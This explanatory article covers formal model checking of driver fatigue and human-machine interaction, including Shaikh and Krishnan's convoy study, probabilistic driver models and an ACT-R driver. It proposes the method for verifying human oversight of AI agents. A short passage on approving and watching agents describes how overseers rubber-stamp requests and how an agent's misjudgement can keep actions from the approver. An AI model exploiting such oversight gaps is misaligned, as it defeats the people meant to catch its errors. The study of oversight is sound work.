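# Model checking of driver fatigue as a template for verifying human oversight of AI agents

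## What does it mean to model-check a person and a machine together?

Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a mathematical model for violations of a stated property. Engineers use it on communication protocols, circuits and safety equipment, where a rare sequence of events can do serious harm and ordinary testing may miss it. Most of these models describe only machines. Since 2012, when Shaikh and Krishnan published a study of driver fatigue, researchers have also modelled a driver who tires or looks away, together with a car that does part of the driving. They can then check whether the car might hand back control when the driver is unfit to take it, and in some versions how likely that is. The same method might work for a person supervising an AI agent, but so far this is only a proposal.

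A person and a machine are modelled together because faults often arise from the way components interact. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe an autonomous vehicle with a path planner, a safety system that slows the car sharply when it strays too far from its path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limits the steering rate at low speed. Each component is simple and sensible on its own. But on a tight turn facing a concrete barrier, the steering limit makes the car stray from its path, the safety system brakes, the lower speed tightens the steering limit further, and the car can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. A driver is another component that can interact badly with the others.

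The human is the hardest component to model formally. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) divides the model needed for verification into the machine, its environment and the human. Engineers can describe the machine because they designed it, and they can describe much of the environment from their knowledge of the application. The behaviour model, which represents the person, has to account for psychological, neurological and social factors that are hard to describe formally.

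### Who drives and who watches

The SAE International standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Levels 2 and 3 are relevant here because both still depend on a person.

At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and the system and corrects mistakes without waiting for a prompt. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, summarises this in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the car does all of the driving under certain conditions, such as motorway traffic jams, but the driver must take over when the car asks. This transfer of control is called a handover or takeover. Under the joint ISO and SAE text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation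 systems*, a Level 3 car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop unaided, so inattention has different consequences. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) associates inattention with potentially fatal accidents at Levels 2 and 3, and with frequent emergency stops at Level 4.

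A person can fail by responding too late to a request, or by not noticing a fault that nobody announces. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the previous edition of the standard, makes a similar distinction between receptivity and monitoring. Someone can be receptive to a fire alarm, and so become aware of it when it sounds, without monitoring it. A Level 3 user has to be receptive, whereas a Level 2 driver has to monitor. The Level 3 user should still react, even without a request, if a tie rod breaks and the car pulls hard to the left, but isn't expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror. To model a late response, we need a clock and a reaction time. To model an unannounced fault, we need a chance of detection, with no alert to start the clock.

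The levels also describe what a person is supposed to do, which may differ from what the person does. Someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver under SAE's definitions. A behaviour model has to describe how the person's actual conduct departs from that role.

Manufacturers and regulators are now dealing with both failures. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reports that China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, planned to take effect on 1 July 2027, requires Level 3 cars to monitor the driver's ability to take over. Mercedes and BMW, meanwhile, are dropping Level 3 for now while their driver assistance takes on more tasks, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. One new Mercedes system can drive a whole urban trip, yet the company classes it as Level 2. The driver must keep both hands on the wheel and take over whenever necessary, according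 to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. As such a system gets better at driving, its driver waits longer for a fault, which may still come without warning.

### Approving and watching an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, for example by running code or clicking through a website. Its overseer is the person who watches it and can approve, refuse or stop its actions. The two basic arrangements are approval and watching. Under approval, the agent sends an approval request before an action and waits for an answer. Under watching, the agent keeps working and the overseer steps in if something looks wrong.

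Real designs mix the two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver sees only consequential actions and obstacles that the agent cannot clear alone. An agent that had to consult its user before each step would rank as less autonomous, however capable it was. The observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build in-house, adopts these five roles and cites SAE's driving levels as a precedent for tying regulation to such a scale.

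Watching an agent resembles Level 2 driving, since the overseer has to find the fault unaided. Approving an agent's actions partly resembles responding to a Level 3 request, but an approval request shows the overseer a proposed action without indicating whether it is harmful. The overseer can answer within two seconds and still commit a miss, which means letting a harmful or wrong action through. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the open design problems for approvers, and add that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about. If the agent wrongly treats an action as routine, the approver never sees it. Measuring how often overseers miss things in practice requires experiments and usage data.

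### States, properties and counterexamples

A state model lists the situations a system can be in and the moves between them. Suppose a driver is either attentive or inattentive, and the car is driving itself, requesting a takeover or under manual control. Together they have two times three, or six, combined states. Every added detail multiplies the count, so models grow quickly. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) cites an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than ten billion states each.

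A behaviour is one path through the model's states, and a property is a precise requirement on such paths. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that a takeover request never arrives while the driver is inattentive. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets a response. The checker either confirms that every behaviour satisfies the property or produces a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates it. Unlike simulation, which tests chosen scenarios, model checking covers every behaviour the model allows. Bounded model checking, however, covers behaviours only up to a fixed number of steps, so with a bound of 60 it misses a violation that first appears at step 61.

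Some things in a model, such as when roadworks will force a takeover request, have no sensible probability, or none that anybody knows. The modeller can leave these open as nondeterministic choices, which have no probabilities attached, and the checker examines every option.

### Adding probabilities

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a behaviour is, or its expected cost. The simplest model it can use is the Markov chain. In discrete time, the system moves in steps, and each move has a fixed probability. *Evaluation of A Resilience Embedded System Using Probabilistic Model-Checking* (2014) gives the defining condition that the probabilities of future states depend only on the current state. This condition is a poor fit for a tired person, whose next lapse may well depend on how long they have been awake. Modellers can address this by including the relevant history in the state,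 so that "attentive after one hour" and "attentive after five hours" become different states with different chances of a lapse. This makes the model larger and leaves more numbers to estimate.

In a continuous-time Markov chain, moves can happen at any moment and have rates instead of probabilities. Calinescu and colleagues state the rule. If the rates out of the present state add up to *E*, the chance of leaving it within time *t* is

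$$1 - e^{-E t}$$

and the chance that the move leads to a particular next state is that state's rate divided by *E*. Say an attentive driver becomes drowsy at a rate of 0.02 per minute and distracted at 0.06 per minute. Then *E* is 0.08, the chance of leaving the attentive state within ten minutes is 1 − e<sup>−0.8</sup>, about 0.55, and three times out of four the move is into distraction.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with added choices. A controller may make these choices, as when a car picks which alert to sound, or the analyst may assume the worst possible choices. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe this worst-case approach in computer security, where the choices represent what an attacker might do.

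The analyst puts questions to these models in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In the syntax of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, one such question is:

`P=? [ F<=3 "inattentive" ]`

This formula means "What is the probability that the driver becomes inattentive within three time steps?" `P=?` stands for "what is the probability", `F` means "at some point in the future", and `<=3` sets the deadline. Replacing `P=?` with `P<0.2` turns the formula into a claim that the probability is below 0.2, so the answer is true or false.

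### A three-minute drive

Suppose a driver starts out attentive, becomes inattentive with probability 0.1 each minute, and does not recover. The probability that the driver is still attentive after three minutes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

| Takeover request after | Driver still attentive | Driver inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 minutes | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 3 minutes | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.271 |

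The probability that the driver is inattentive when a request comes after three minutes is therefore 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which matches the formula above. A continuous-time chain with a lapse rate of about 0.105 per minute agrees with all three rows and also gives probabilities for the times between them, such as about 0.146 after 90 seconds.

If the timing is left open, so that the request may come after one, two or three minutes, the model becomes an MDP and no longer has a single failure probability. PRISM's *The P operator*, a page of the tool's manual, describes two queries for this case, `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?`, which return the lowest and highest probability over all ways of resolving the choice. Here the failure probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.271. If traffic records showed the three times to be equally likely, the choice could be replaced by equal probabilities, and the failure probability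 would be the average over the three times, 0.187. Without such records, the average is a guess and the model supports only the range.

A checker without probabilities reports only whether failure is possible. A counterexample might show a person who is attentive in the first minute, inattentive in the second, and receives a request in the third. The checker would produce the same result if the chance of a lapse were one in a billion, so it can compare designs only crudely. But when it finds no violation, that result does not depend on an estimate of the lapse rate.

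Worst-case analysis of an MDP normally assumes that whoever resolves the choice can see the whole current state, including the driver's attention. That makes no difference in the example above, because a driver who has lapsed stays lapsed. Suppose instead that an inattentive driver recovers with probability 0.5 each minute. A request at a time fixed in advance then fails with probability 0.1, 0.14 or 0.156, depending on the minute. An adversary who can see the driver would send the request at the first lapse, raising the probability of failure back to 0.271. A helpful controller with the same view would hold the request until the driver was attentive, if that happened in time, and lower the probability to 0.025. The timing of roadworks doesn't depend on the driver's attention, so the adversary's figure is too pessimistic for them.

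### A guarantee about the model

The figure 0.271 is exact for a model with two driver states and one invented probability. With a lapse probability of 0.05 per minute it would be 0.143, and with 0.2 it would be 0.488. Allowing recovery, as above, cuts 0.271 to 0.156 with the lapse rate unchanged. The checker would compute each of these figures correctly, but its results don't show which one describes a real driver. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system", so the result applies to real driving only as far as the model fits it.

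This is true of any verified system, but it matters more when the system includes a person. Calinescu and colleagues note that the rates for their car's controller are easy to determine. A controller that takes 500 milliseconds to act has a rate of two per second, and engineers can establish such times from the code. The rates at which a driver moves between levels of attention are much harder to determine and have to be estimated. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe one group that learned the habits of insulin-pump users from clinical data, and another that converted expert judgements about working conditions in a pharmacy into human error rates. Both methods produce usable numbers, but these contain errors that carry through to the checker's answer. Some important factors may not be directly measurable. Wang and Pinto class vigilance, workload and trust as hidden states, which researchers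 understand qualitatively but struggle to define precisely.

Even a rough model can be useful. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that formal methods can also be used to question the assumptions behind a design while it is still easy to change. Counterexamples are well suited to this because each is a single sequence of events that an engineer can try to reproduce in a driving simulator. If the sequence occurs there, the flaw is real, even if the model was crude. A result with no counterexamples can't be confirmed this way, because it depends on the model having left out nothing that matters.

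## What did the first driver-fatigue study check, and what did it find?

Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a tiring driver in a convoy of vehicles with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a vehicle's speed to keep a set gap to the one in front. Using bounded model checking, they found two ways the driver and the cruise control could together become unsafe. The cruise control could slow the vehicle, making the journey long enough to exhaust the driver, and a driver who overrode it could get too close to the vehicle ahead. The checker found no violation when the route was fixed and the cruise control was always on. The study used no probabilities; probabilistic driver models came from other groups.

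### Earlier work on confused pilots

The approach grew out of research on mode confusion, in which an operator believes a machine is in one mode when it is in another. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, looked for mode confusion by writing two small models, one of an airliner's autopilot and one of what a pilot might plausibly believe about it. A checker then ran both models on every possible sequence of inputs and searched for a point where they diverged.

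Rushby's example came from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. One captain had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off there. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed the function that would otherwise have ended the climb. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the climb rate, which took the autopilot out of that mode and left nothing to stop the aircraft at 5,000 feet. The captain stepped in, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Rushby's checker found this sequence in 0.24 seconds. When he applied a repair that two other researchers had proposed, the checker found that it introduced a new disagreement.

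Rushby also gave his imaginary pilot a faulty memory, using a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, for no particular reason and regardless of how long the pilot had been flying. He acknowledged that his approach does not address problems caused by excessive demands on an operator's attention. Shaikh and Krishnan, who cite his paper, modelled a driver whose abilities decline because of time at the wheel and difficult terrain.

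The first driver-fatigue study had little existing safety practice to build on. It notes that ISO 26262, a functional safety standard, does not explicitly describe the role of the human user. Wang and Pinto complain more broadly that safety analysis has traditionally treated the operator only as someone who might mitigate a hazard, although humans fail too.

### Three models and one loop

Shaikh and Krishnan's environment model contains what neither the driver nor the vehicle controls, such as terrain, obstacles and bends. The system model contains the vehicle's speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and the state of the cruise control. The behaviour model contains the driver's fatigue, ability to perceive hazards and reaction time.

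Hours at the wheel and difficult terrain raise fatigue, which weakens hazard perception. Reaction time depends on fatigue, hazard perception and whether the driver gives commands by game pad, speech or a combination of methods. Reaction time and speed determine how much distance the driver needs to stop safely.

The program advances all three models in a loop. On each pass it does the following:

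1. It computes the inputs to the environment, then to the vehicle, then to the driver.
2. It computes each model's outputs from those inputs and the model's current state.
3. It updates each model's state, including the driver's fatigue.
4. It checks the safety properties, which appear in the program as assertions, or conditions that must be true whenever the program reaches them.

The rule for the driver's inputs shows how the pieces connect:

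$$B'_I = f_{BI}(B_S, E_O, S_O)$$

Here *B*, *E* and *S* stand for the behaviour, environment and system models, the subscripts for input, output and state, and the prime marks a new value. The driver's input therefore depends on the driver's own state and on the outputs of the environment and the vehicle. The driver can affect the environment only through the vehicle.

Shaikh and Krishnan note that the order of the updates needs care, and their description of the loop differs from their equations on this point. In the description, a hazard can reach the driver in the same pass it appears. The equations, read literally, give the driver the outputs of the previous pass, so the hazard would arrive one pass late. That is a long delay if a pass stands for a whole section of road.

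### From C code to a formula

The researchers wrote the models in the C programming language and checked them with CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs. Engineers from the car industry told them informally that the approach was simple enough to use, because the engineers' own models are code fragments that translate easily into C.

CBMC translates the program into a logical formula instead of running it, and the formula's solutions describe the runs that violate an assertion (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023, *The C Bounded Model Checker*). A general-purpose solver then looks for a solution. If it finds one, CBMC turns it into a step-by-step trace, which is the counterexample. To leave a choice open, the modeller calls a function such as `nondet_uint()`, which may return any non-negative whole number that fits in memory, and the formula covers all of them.

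One example is a short function meant to return the absolute value of a number. A tester could try millions of inputs without seeing it fail. The solver took about four milliseconds to find the only 32-bit integer for which it fails, −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart is too large to store.

A formula has no loops, so CBMC first replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its contents. This number is the bound. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* explains that CBMC can test whether the bound is high enough by adding an unwinding assertion after the last copy, a check that the loop has finished by that point. If CBMC proves this assertion, the result covers every run of the loop.

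Shaikh and Krishnan typically used a bound of 100. On a low-end computer with a 1.2 GHz processor, CBMC settled every scenario in under five seconds. They state that 100 is enough to explore all behaviours, but this rests on their own judgement because CBMC could not prove the unwinding assertion, "given the calculations involved". They may well be right, since the example route they print has only five sections, and 100 passes are ample if each pass covers one section. Strictly, though, the scenarios that passed are verified only up to the bound. According to Debian's *cbmc* manual page, the tool has added unwinding assertions by default since version 6.0, so anyone repeating the study now would have to resolve the problem or switch the check off.

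### Combining effects that nobody had measured together

Each available experiment had studied a few factors, but none covered time driven, terrain and input mode together, and the literature described terrain's effect on fatigue only qualitatively. Shaikh and Krishnan filled the gap with what they call integrator functions, which combine the values produced by two separate models into one. Since they didn't know the right way to combine the values, they wrote several candidate integrators and made the choice among them nondeterministic, so that CBMC examines all of them.

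Suppose, with invented numbers, that hours at the wheel give a fatigue score of 3 and terrain gives a score of 2. The candidate ways to combine them are the sum (5), the product (6) and the larger of the two (3). If a driver is unsafe above 7, all three candidates pass, so it doesn't matter which is right. If the limit is 5.5, CBMC reports a violation that uses the product, because the check fails if even one candidate exceeds the limit.

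A pass is therefore reliable as long as the true combination is among the candidates. Shaikh and Krishnan tried only simple arithmetic operators, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which classes of function are realistic. Rough terrain might have little effect on a fresh driver but a large effect on a tired one. The true score could then be 9, above the limit of 7 that all three candidates stayed within.

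In the code that Shaikh and Krishnan print, the integrator chooses how to combine the two scores each time the program calls it. Taken literally, the code lets CBMC add the scores on one section of the route and multiply them on the next, although there is no reason to think that the way they combine in a driver changes along the route. A pass is still valid, because it covers these mixtures as well as the consistent cases, but a counterexample might depend on a mixture. Making the choice once, before the loop starts, would prevent this.

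### Three scenarios in a convoy

The case study concerns a convoy in which an unexpected event, such as an explosion, might make a driver accelerate into the vehicle ahead. Shaikh and Krishnan give pseudocode for a basic version of the convoy's cruise control, which slows the vehicle when the gap is smaller than the driver's setting and speeds it up when the gap is larger. The version they checked also widens the gap as the journey goes on, to allow for the tired driver's weaker hazard perception.

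The general checks showed that a small gap was safe if the driver was not too tired and used a game pad. Even a large gap was unsafe if the driver was tired and could give commands only by speech. These findings are relative, with no distances or reaction times given.

The study checked two properties in three scenarios. The first property is that the vehicle always keeps the desired gap for the current control mode and level of fatigue. The second is that using the cruise control does not increase the driver's fatigue. In this model fatigue rises with time at the wheel, so the second property would fail on almost any journey if it ruled out every increase. In the first scenario, the study actually checked whether fatigue passed a threshold, which is a more sensible requirement.

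| Scenario | Route | Control mode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered speed | Open choice | Cruise control on | Fatigue property fails |
| Manual override | Fixed | Open choice | Gap property fails |
| Best case | Fixed | Cruise control on | Both properties hold |

In the first scenario, the vehicle slows down to keep its gap, which makes the journey longer and the driver more tired. The tired driver needs a larger gap, so the vehicle slows down again. After a few repetitions, the driver has been on the road long enough for fatigue to exceed the acceptable level. Shaikh and Krishnan's description is not quite consistent, because they list the desired gap as a fixed quantity but attribute the failure to a growing gap. A growing gap fits their fatigue-sensitive cruise control, so the program probably did increase it.

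This is the study's most useful result, because the harm appears only when the vehicle's response feeds back into the driver's condition. Someone who reviewed the cruise control without a model of the driver could easily approve giving a tired driver more room, which is a reasonable safety measure. The result applies to a cruise control that adapts to fatigue in this way, and it is not evidence that ordinary cruise control tires drivers.

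The second scenario is less informative. In some counterexamples the driver overrides the cruise control, accelerates and closes the gap. In others the driver switches to manual control and later becomes unsafe for another reason, such as fatigue. It is unsurprising that drivers can get too close if nothing in the model warns or restrains them. Shaikh and Krishnan concede that such cases are hard to avoid unless the model includes speed or proximity alerts. Adding an alert, along with assumptions about how drivers respond to it, would have made the test more demanding.

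The third scenario passes because the fixed route ends before the slowing can do harm, and the fixed control mode prevents the driver from overriding anything. The result applies to that route, and a longer one could still fail.

### The slowing loop in numbers

The following numbers are invented. A route has five legs of 100 km each. On each leg, the cruise control holds a speed of 100 km/h minus 10 km/h for every hour already driven. The property to check is that the driver spends no more than six hours at the wheel.

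| Leg | Hours already driven | Speed (km/h) | Time for the leg (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 90 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 78.9 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 66.2 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 4.89 | 51.1 | 1.96 |

At a constant 100 km/h, the trip would take five hours. Because the car slows down, it takes about 6.8 hours, and the driver passes the six-hour limit roughly 57 km into the last leg. A checker with a bound of four legs would report no violation, because the driver has been at the wheel for only 4.9 hours by the end of the fourth leg. A fixed route of four legs passes for the same reason.

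On a longer route, a sixth leg would take more than three hours at about 32 km/h. The formula would then give a speed just below zero for the seventh leg, so the vehicle would never arrive. A program that loops until the vehicle reaches its destination would have no upper limit on the number of passes through the loop, so no bound could satisfy the unwinding assertion. According to the CProver manual, CBMC may also fail to work out a bound automatically when the number of passes depends heavily on the data.

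The verdict also depends on the invented figure of 10 km/h. If the cruise control took off only 5 km/h for each hour driven, the trip would take about 5.6 hours and satisfy the property. If the model allowed either figure, the checker would report a violation and show the run with 10 km/h. To choose the right figure, we would need to know how quickly drivers tire and how strongly the cruise control responds. A rest stop could also interrupt the loop, but this example doesn't include one, and neither does Shaikh and Krishnan's account of their model.

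### Errors in the model itself

A checker analyses the program as written, which may not be the program its writers intended. In C, a `switch` statement jumps to the matching case and then runs every later case until it reaches a `break`. The code that Shaikh and Krishnan print for the reaction time has no breaks. If run as printed, it would set the reaction time of a driver with a game pad to "okay", then overwrite that with "slow", the value for speech, and then with "fast", the value for combined input. All three kinds of driver would end up with "fast".

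A second `switch` multiplies the reaction time by a fatigue factor. Without `break` statements, it would multiply an exhausted driver's time by all three factors. If these were 2 for exhausted, 1.5 for tired and 1 for normal (again, invented numbers), an exhausted driver would take three times as long to react as a normal one, instead of the intended twice as long.

Shaikh and Krishnan may have shortened the code for print. Their results differ between game pads and speech, which suggests that the version they checked had the breaks. CBMC would not have flagged missing breaks, because they are legal in C and its built-in checks look for errors such as division by zero and arithmetic overflow. CBMC can also report success without checking anything. When Kroening and colleagues ran it on their absolute-value function without specifying any property, it printed "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL".

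Even with correct code, the modelled driver may not behave like a real one. Shaikh and Krishnan write that "we do not validate the behaviour model", and suggest treating it as a record of their assumptions about the human user. Their data came from studies of several tasks. They took hazard perception from research on remotely operated ground robots, and reaction times from an experiment in which people controlled sensors on simulated unmanned vehicles. The fatigue variables came from research on general driving conditions, because they had nothing better for convoys. They also pieced together the vehicle model from published sources, since manufacturers keep most such models private.

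Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that verifying an invalid model may also find problems that the actual system does not have. Shaikh and Krishnan overlook this when they write that, once CBMC finds a counterexample, "we can be sure that the system is unsafe". If the counterexample depends on an unrealistic integrator, real drivers may never reproduce it.

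Rushby expected false alarms of this kind and saw them as a reason to refine a model. He deliberately kept his models loose, so they allowed some physically impossible sequences of events. If a loose model never violates a safety property, a more accurate model that allows fewer behaviours won't either. This argument works only if the loose model includes everything the real system can do. A short list of arithmetic operators doesn't guarantee this, so the study's passes are open to doubt as well as its failures.

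CBMC could support a looser model of fatigue. A modeller could let fatigue take any value on each loop iteration, assuming it never falls while the person is driving, instead of listing candidate functions. A successful check would then cover every combination of factors that obeys the assumption, including those nobody had thought of. It would also produce more false alarms, such as a driver who is exhausted after the first minute. Further assumptions could remove the most absurd cases, but each would need evidence.

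A second round of checking can also help sort the alarms. Byrnes and Sturton did this in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, which studied mode confusion under the international standard for adaptive cruise control. Their first check found 116 violations of four properties that make a system's modes easier to follow. They then modelled the physical motion of the cars in eight traffic scenarios, with a driver who acts on a mistaken belief about the mode and corrects the error after a delay. In this second model, 62 of the 116 violations could lead to danger. Their modelled driver does not tire, but the same procedure could test whether the speeds and gaps in each of CBMC's fatigue counterexamples are physically possible. It would not detect whether the modelled driver tires in an unrealistic way, which only data on real drivers can reveal.

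## What do probabilistic models of drivers and operators add?

Probabilistic models can estimate how likely a driver or operator is to fail, which Shaikh and Krishnan's checker could not do. One study used recordings from a driving simulator to estimate the chance that a distracted driver leaves the road. Another modelled a driver using a theory of cognition and designed an assistance system that halved the modelled chance of a crash. A third calculated how much a drone operator's fatigue lengthens a mission. The comparisons in all three studies are more useful than the absolute figures, because the underlying probabilities were either estimated from a handful of people or assumed.

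*Stochastic Modelling and Analysis of Driver Behaviour* (Cerone and Zhao, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, set at a junction without traffic lights where drivers turning left must give way to oncoming cars. Each driver has one fixed probability of giving way and another, normally higher, of braking when the junction turns out to be occupied. The paper mentions fatigue only as a possible reason for failing to do either, along with stress, alcohol and distraction. To study a tired driver, an analyst would have to lower the two probabilities by hand and guess how far. The model does let experience change a driver, who may approach the junction more cautiously after a near-collision. In one version, this caution fades over the next few visits. Counting past events in a similar way can represent growing tiredness, as the drone study shows.

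### From steering data to a Markov chain

Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, took their probabilities from recordings. They asked several people to drive four courses in a car simulator and collected over an hour of data. A phone app prompted the drivers to answer calls or texts at the wheel, while a Kinect camera tracked their wrists, elbows and shoulders. The researchers then built the model in five steps:

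1. They sorted the recordings into 50 groups according to the next four seconds of road, including its curvature, its edges, any obstacles and the car's distance from the lane centre.
2. They split each group into three according to the driver's posture over the past two seconds, which gave 150 clusters.
3. For each cluster, they took the steering over the following 1.2 seconds and used a simple vehicle model, at about 60 miles per hour, to compute where the car would go.
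4. They counted how many of these paths ended in the right lane, in the left lane or off the road. The shares became transition probabilities.
5. They linked clusters into a Markov chain that follows a particular road.

The road has a straight section, a right turn, a left turn and another straight section. One version has an obstacle just before the right turn. The researchers used PRISM, with an added algorithm for uncertain probabilities, to compute the chances of four outcomes.

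| Property | Outcome |
|---|---|
| P1 | The car leaves the road |
| P2 | The car reaches the end without swerving |
| P3 | The car reaches the end without leaving the right lane |
| P4 | The car reaches the end without braking |

Sadigh and colleagues report results for three drivers. All three were more likely to leave the road when distracted, though by different amounts. The obstacle also raised the risk for all three. The second driver often ended up in the left lane, and the third rarely braked, while the other two braked often. The researchers published these results as charts, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. Three people in a simulator are too few to establish how drivers in general behave, though they do show that drivers differ.

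The probabilities for unusual situations must also rest on few independent examples. An hour contains 3,000 separate windows of 1.2 seconds, or 20 per cluster if they are spread evenly. The simulator recorded steering every 30 milliseconds, which gives many more overlapping windows, but neighbouring windows are almost identical.

### What "95% confidence" means in this model

To allow for estimation errors, the model gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The simpler of its two methods starts from an estimate *p*<sub>0</sub> and a "confidence level" *CL*, and uses the range

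$$[\,CL \times p_0,\ (2 - CL) \times p_0\,]$$

With an estimate of 0.2 and a level of 0.95, the range runs from 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 to 1.05 × 0.2 = 0.21. Raising the level to 0.99 narrows it to between 0.198 and 0.202. The level expresses how far the modeller trusts the estimate, so 0.95 means a margin of 5% either way. A statistical confidence interval instead widens as the level rises, because it takes a wider range to be more confident of including the true value.

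The formula also does not account for the amount of data. The table compares it with Wilson confidence intervals, a standard type for proportions, for an event that occurs in a fifth of the observations.

| Level | Formula in the driver model | Ordinary interval, 4 events in 20 | Ordinary interval, 200 events in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.23 |
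| 99% | 0.198 to 0.202 | 0.06 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.23 |

An ordinary 95% interval as narrow as 0.19 to 0.21 would take about 6,000 independent observations. The problem is worse for rare events. If a manoeuvre never occurred in the recordings, its estimated probability and both ends of its range are zero. The manoeuvre is then impossible in the model, however short the recordings were.

Sadigh and colleagues preferred a second method, which keeps every set of probabilities that explains the data nearly as well as the best-fitting set. The confidence level determines what counts as "nearly" through the chi-squared distribution. The printed formula is also backwards, so raising the confidence level narrows the range of probabilities kept. For three possible outcomes, the researchers use three degrees of freedom, and a level of 95% gives a cut-off of about 0.35 instead of the usual 7.8 or so.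 A cut-off of 0.35 would normally define a 5% region. Their results are consistent with the printed formula, since the computed risk of leaving the road falls as the level rises from 60% to 99%.

If anything, properly calibrated ranges would strengthen their warning that a model without any uncertainty is too optimistic. Suppose a driver has a 0.2 chance of leaving the road on each of four stretches. The chance of leaving it somewhere is then 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 0.59. If the chance on each stretch ranges from 0.19 to 0.21, the overall chance lies between 0.57 and 0.61. Twenty observations support a range of 0.08 to 0.42 on each stretch, which puts the overall chance between 0.28 and 0.89.

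The upper figure assumes the worst on all four stretches at once, which may be too pessimistic because an estimate could be too low for one bend and too high for the next. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that models with ranges are comparatively easy to solve because the ranges in different states do not depend on each other. This independence also lets the checker combine extremes that no real driver would show together.

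### Attention that never changes

Each result in the simulator study assumes that the driver's attention does not change. For an attentive driver, P1 counts only runs in which the driver stays attentive until the car leaves the road. Sadigh and colleagues left changes in attention to future work, giving the example of a driver who concentrates through a turn and becomes distracted on the straight.

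The model can therefore estimate how distraction affects driving, but not how often drivers become distracted. In an invented example, a driver leaves the road with probability 0.2 when attentive and 0.6 when distracted. If the driver is distracted on one trip in ten, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the driver is distracted on half of all trips, it rises to 0.4. The simulator study provides estimates of the probabilities for attentive and distracted driving, but not of the share of distracted trips. Calinescu and colleagues also had to model how attention changes, because their controller tries to keep the driver attentive.

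The definition of attention is also narrow because it relies on posture. Drivers with both hands on the wheel count as attentive, and those who appear to be holding a phone or texting count as distracted. A driver who stares blankly at the road with both hands on the wheel therefore counts as attentive. This is a serious gap for fatigue, which may not change a person's posture until it is far advanced.

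### A driver built from a theory of cognition

In *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019) objected that the simulator study did not explicitly model the driver's thinking or use its analysis to design a safer car, and they set out to do both.

The driver model comes from ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), which the psychologist John Anderson first presented in 1983. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a framework for writing programs that simulate how people perceive, remember, decide and act, including limits such as forgetting. In 2006, Dario Salvucci used it to build a driver for multi-lane highways, with three modules that run in turn. The control module steers using one point close to the car and another further up the road, and adjusts speed according to the gap ahead. The monitoring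 module occasionally checks for vehicles in front or behind in either lane and stores what it finds. The decision module determines whether to change lanes.

A program like this has far too many possible states to check directly. *To Err is Human* (Eiras, 2018), the master's thesis behind the paper, estimated that a fine grid of positions, speeds and accelerations would need nearly seven billion states for the control module alone. Eiras avoided the grid by simulating every lane change in advance and storing the results in a table. The Markov chain then jumps from the start of the manoeuvre to its end. One of the resulting models had 257 states.

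Eiras also replaced the monitoring and decision modules with a formula. A driver in the right lane, behind a slower car, decides to change lanes with probability

$$P(\text{change lane}) = e^{-\alpha h}$$

where *h* is the time gap to the car ahead in seconds and *α* depends on the type of driver. The thesis uses 1 for aggressive drivers, 0.6 for average ones and 0.4 for cautious ones. At a gap of two seconds, the chances of deciding to move out are 0.14, 0.30 and 0.45. The aggressive driver tends to wait until the gap is small, which leaves less room for the manoeuvre. Random errors in the perceived distance stand in for imperfect perception.

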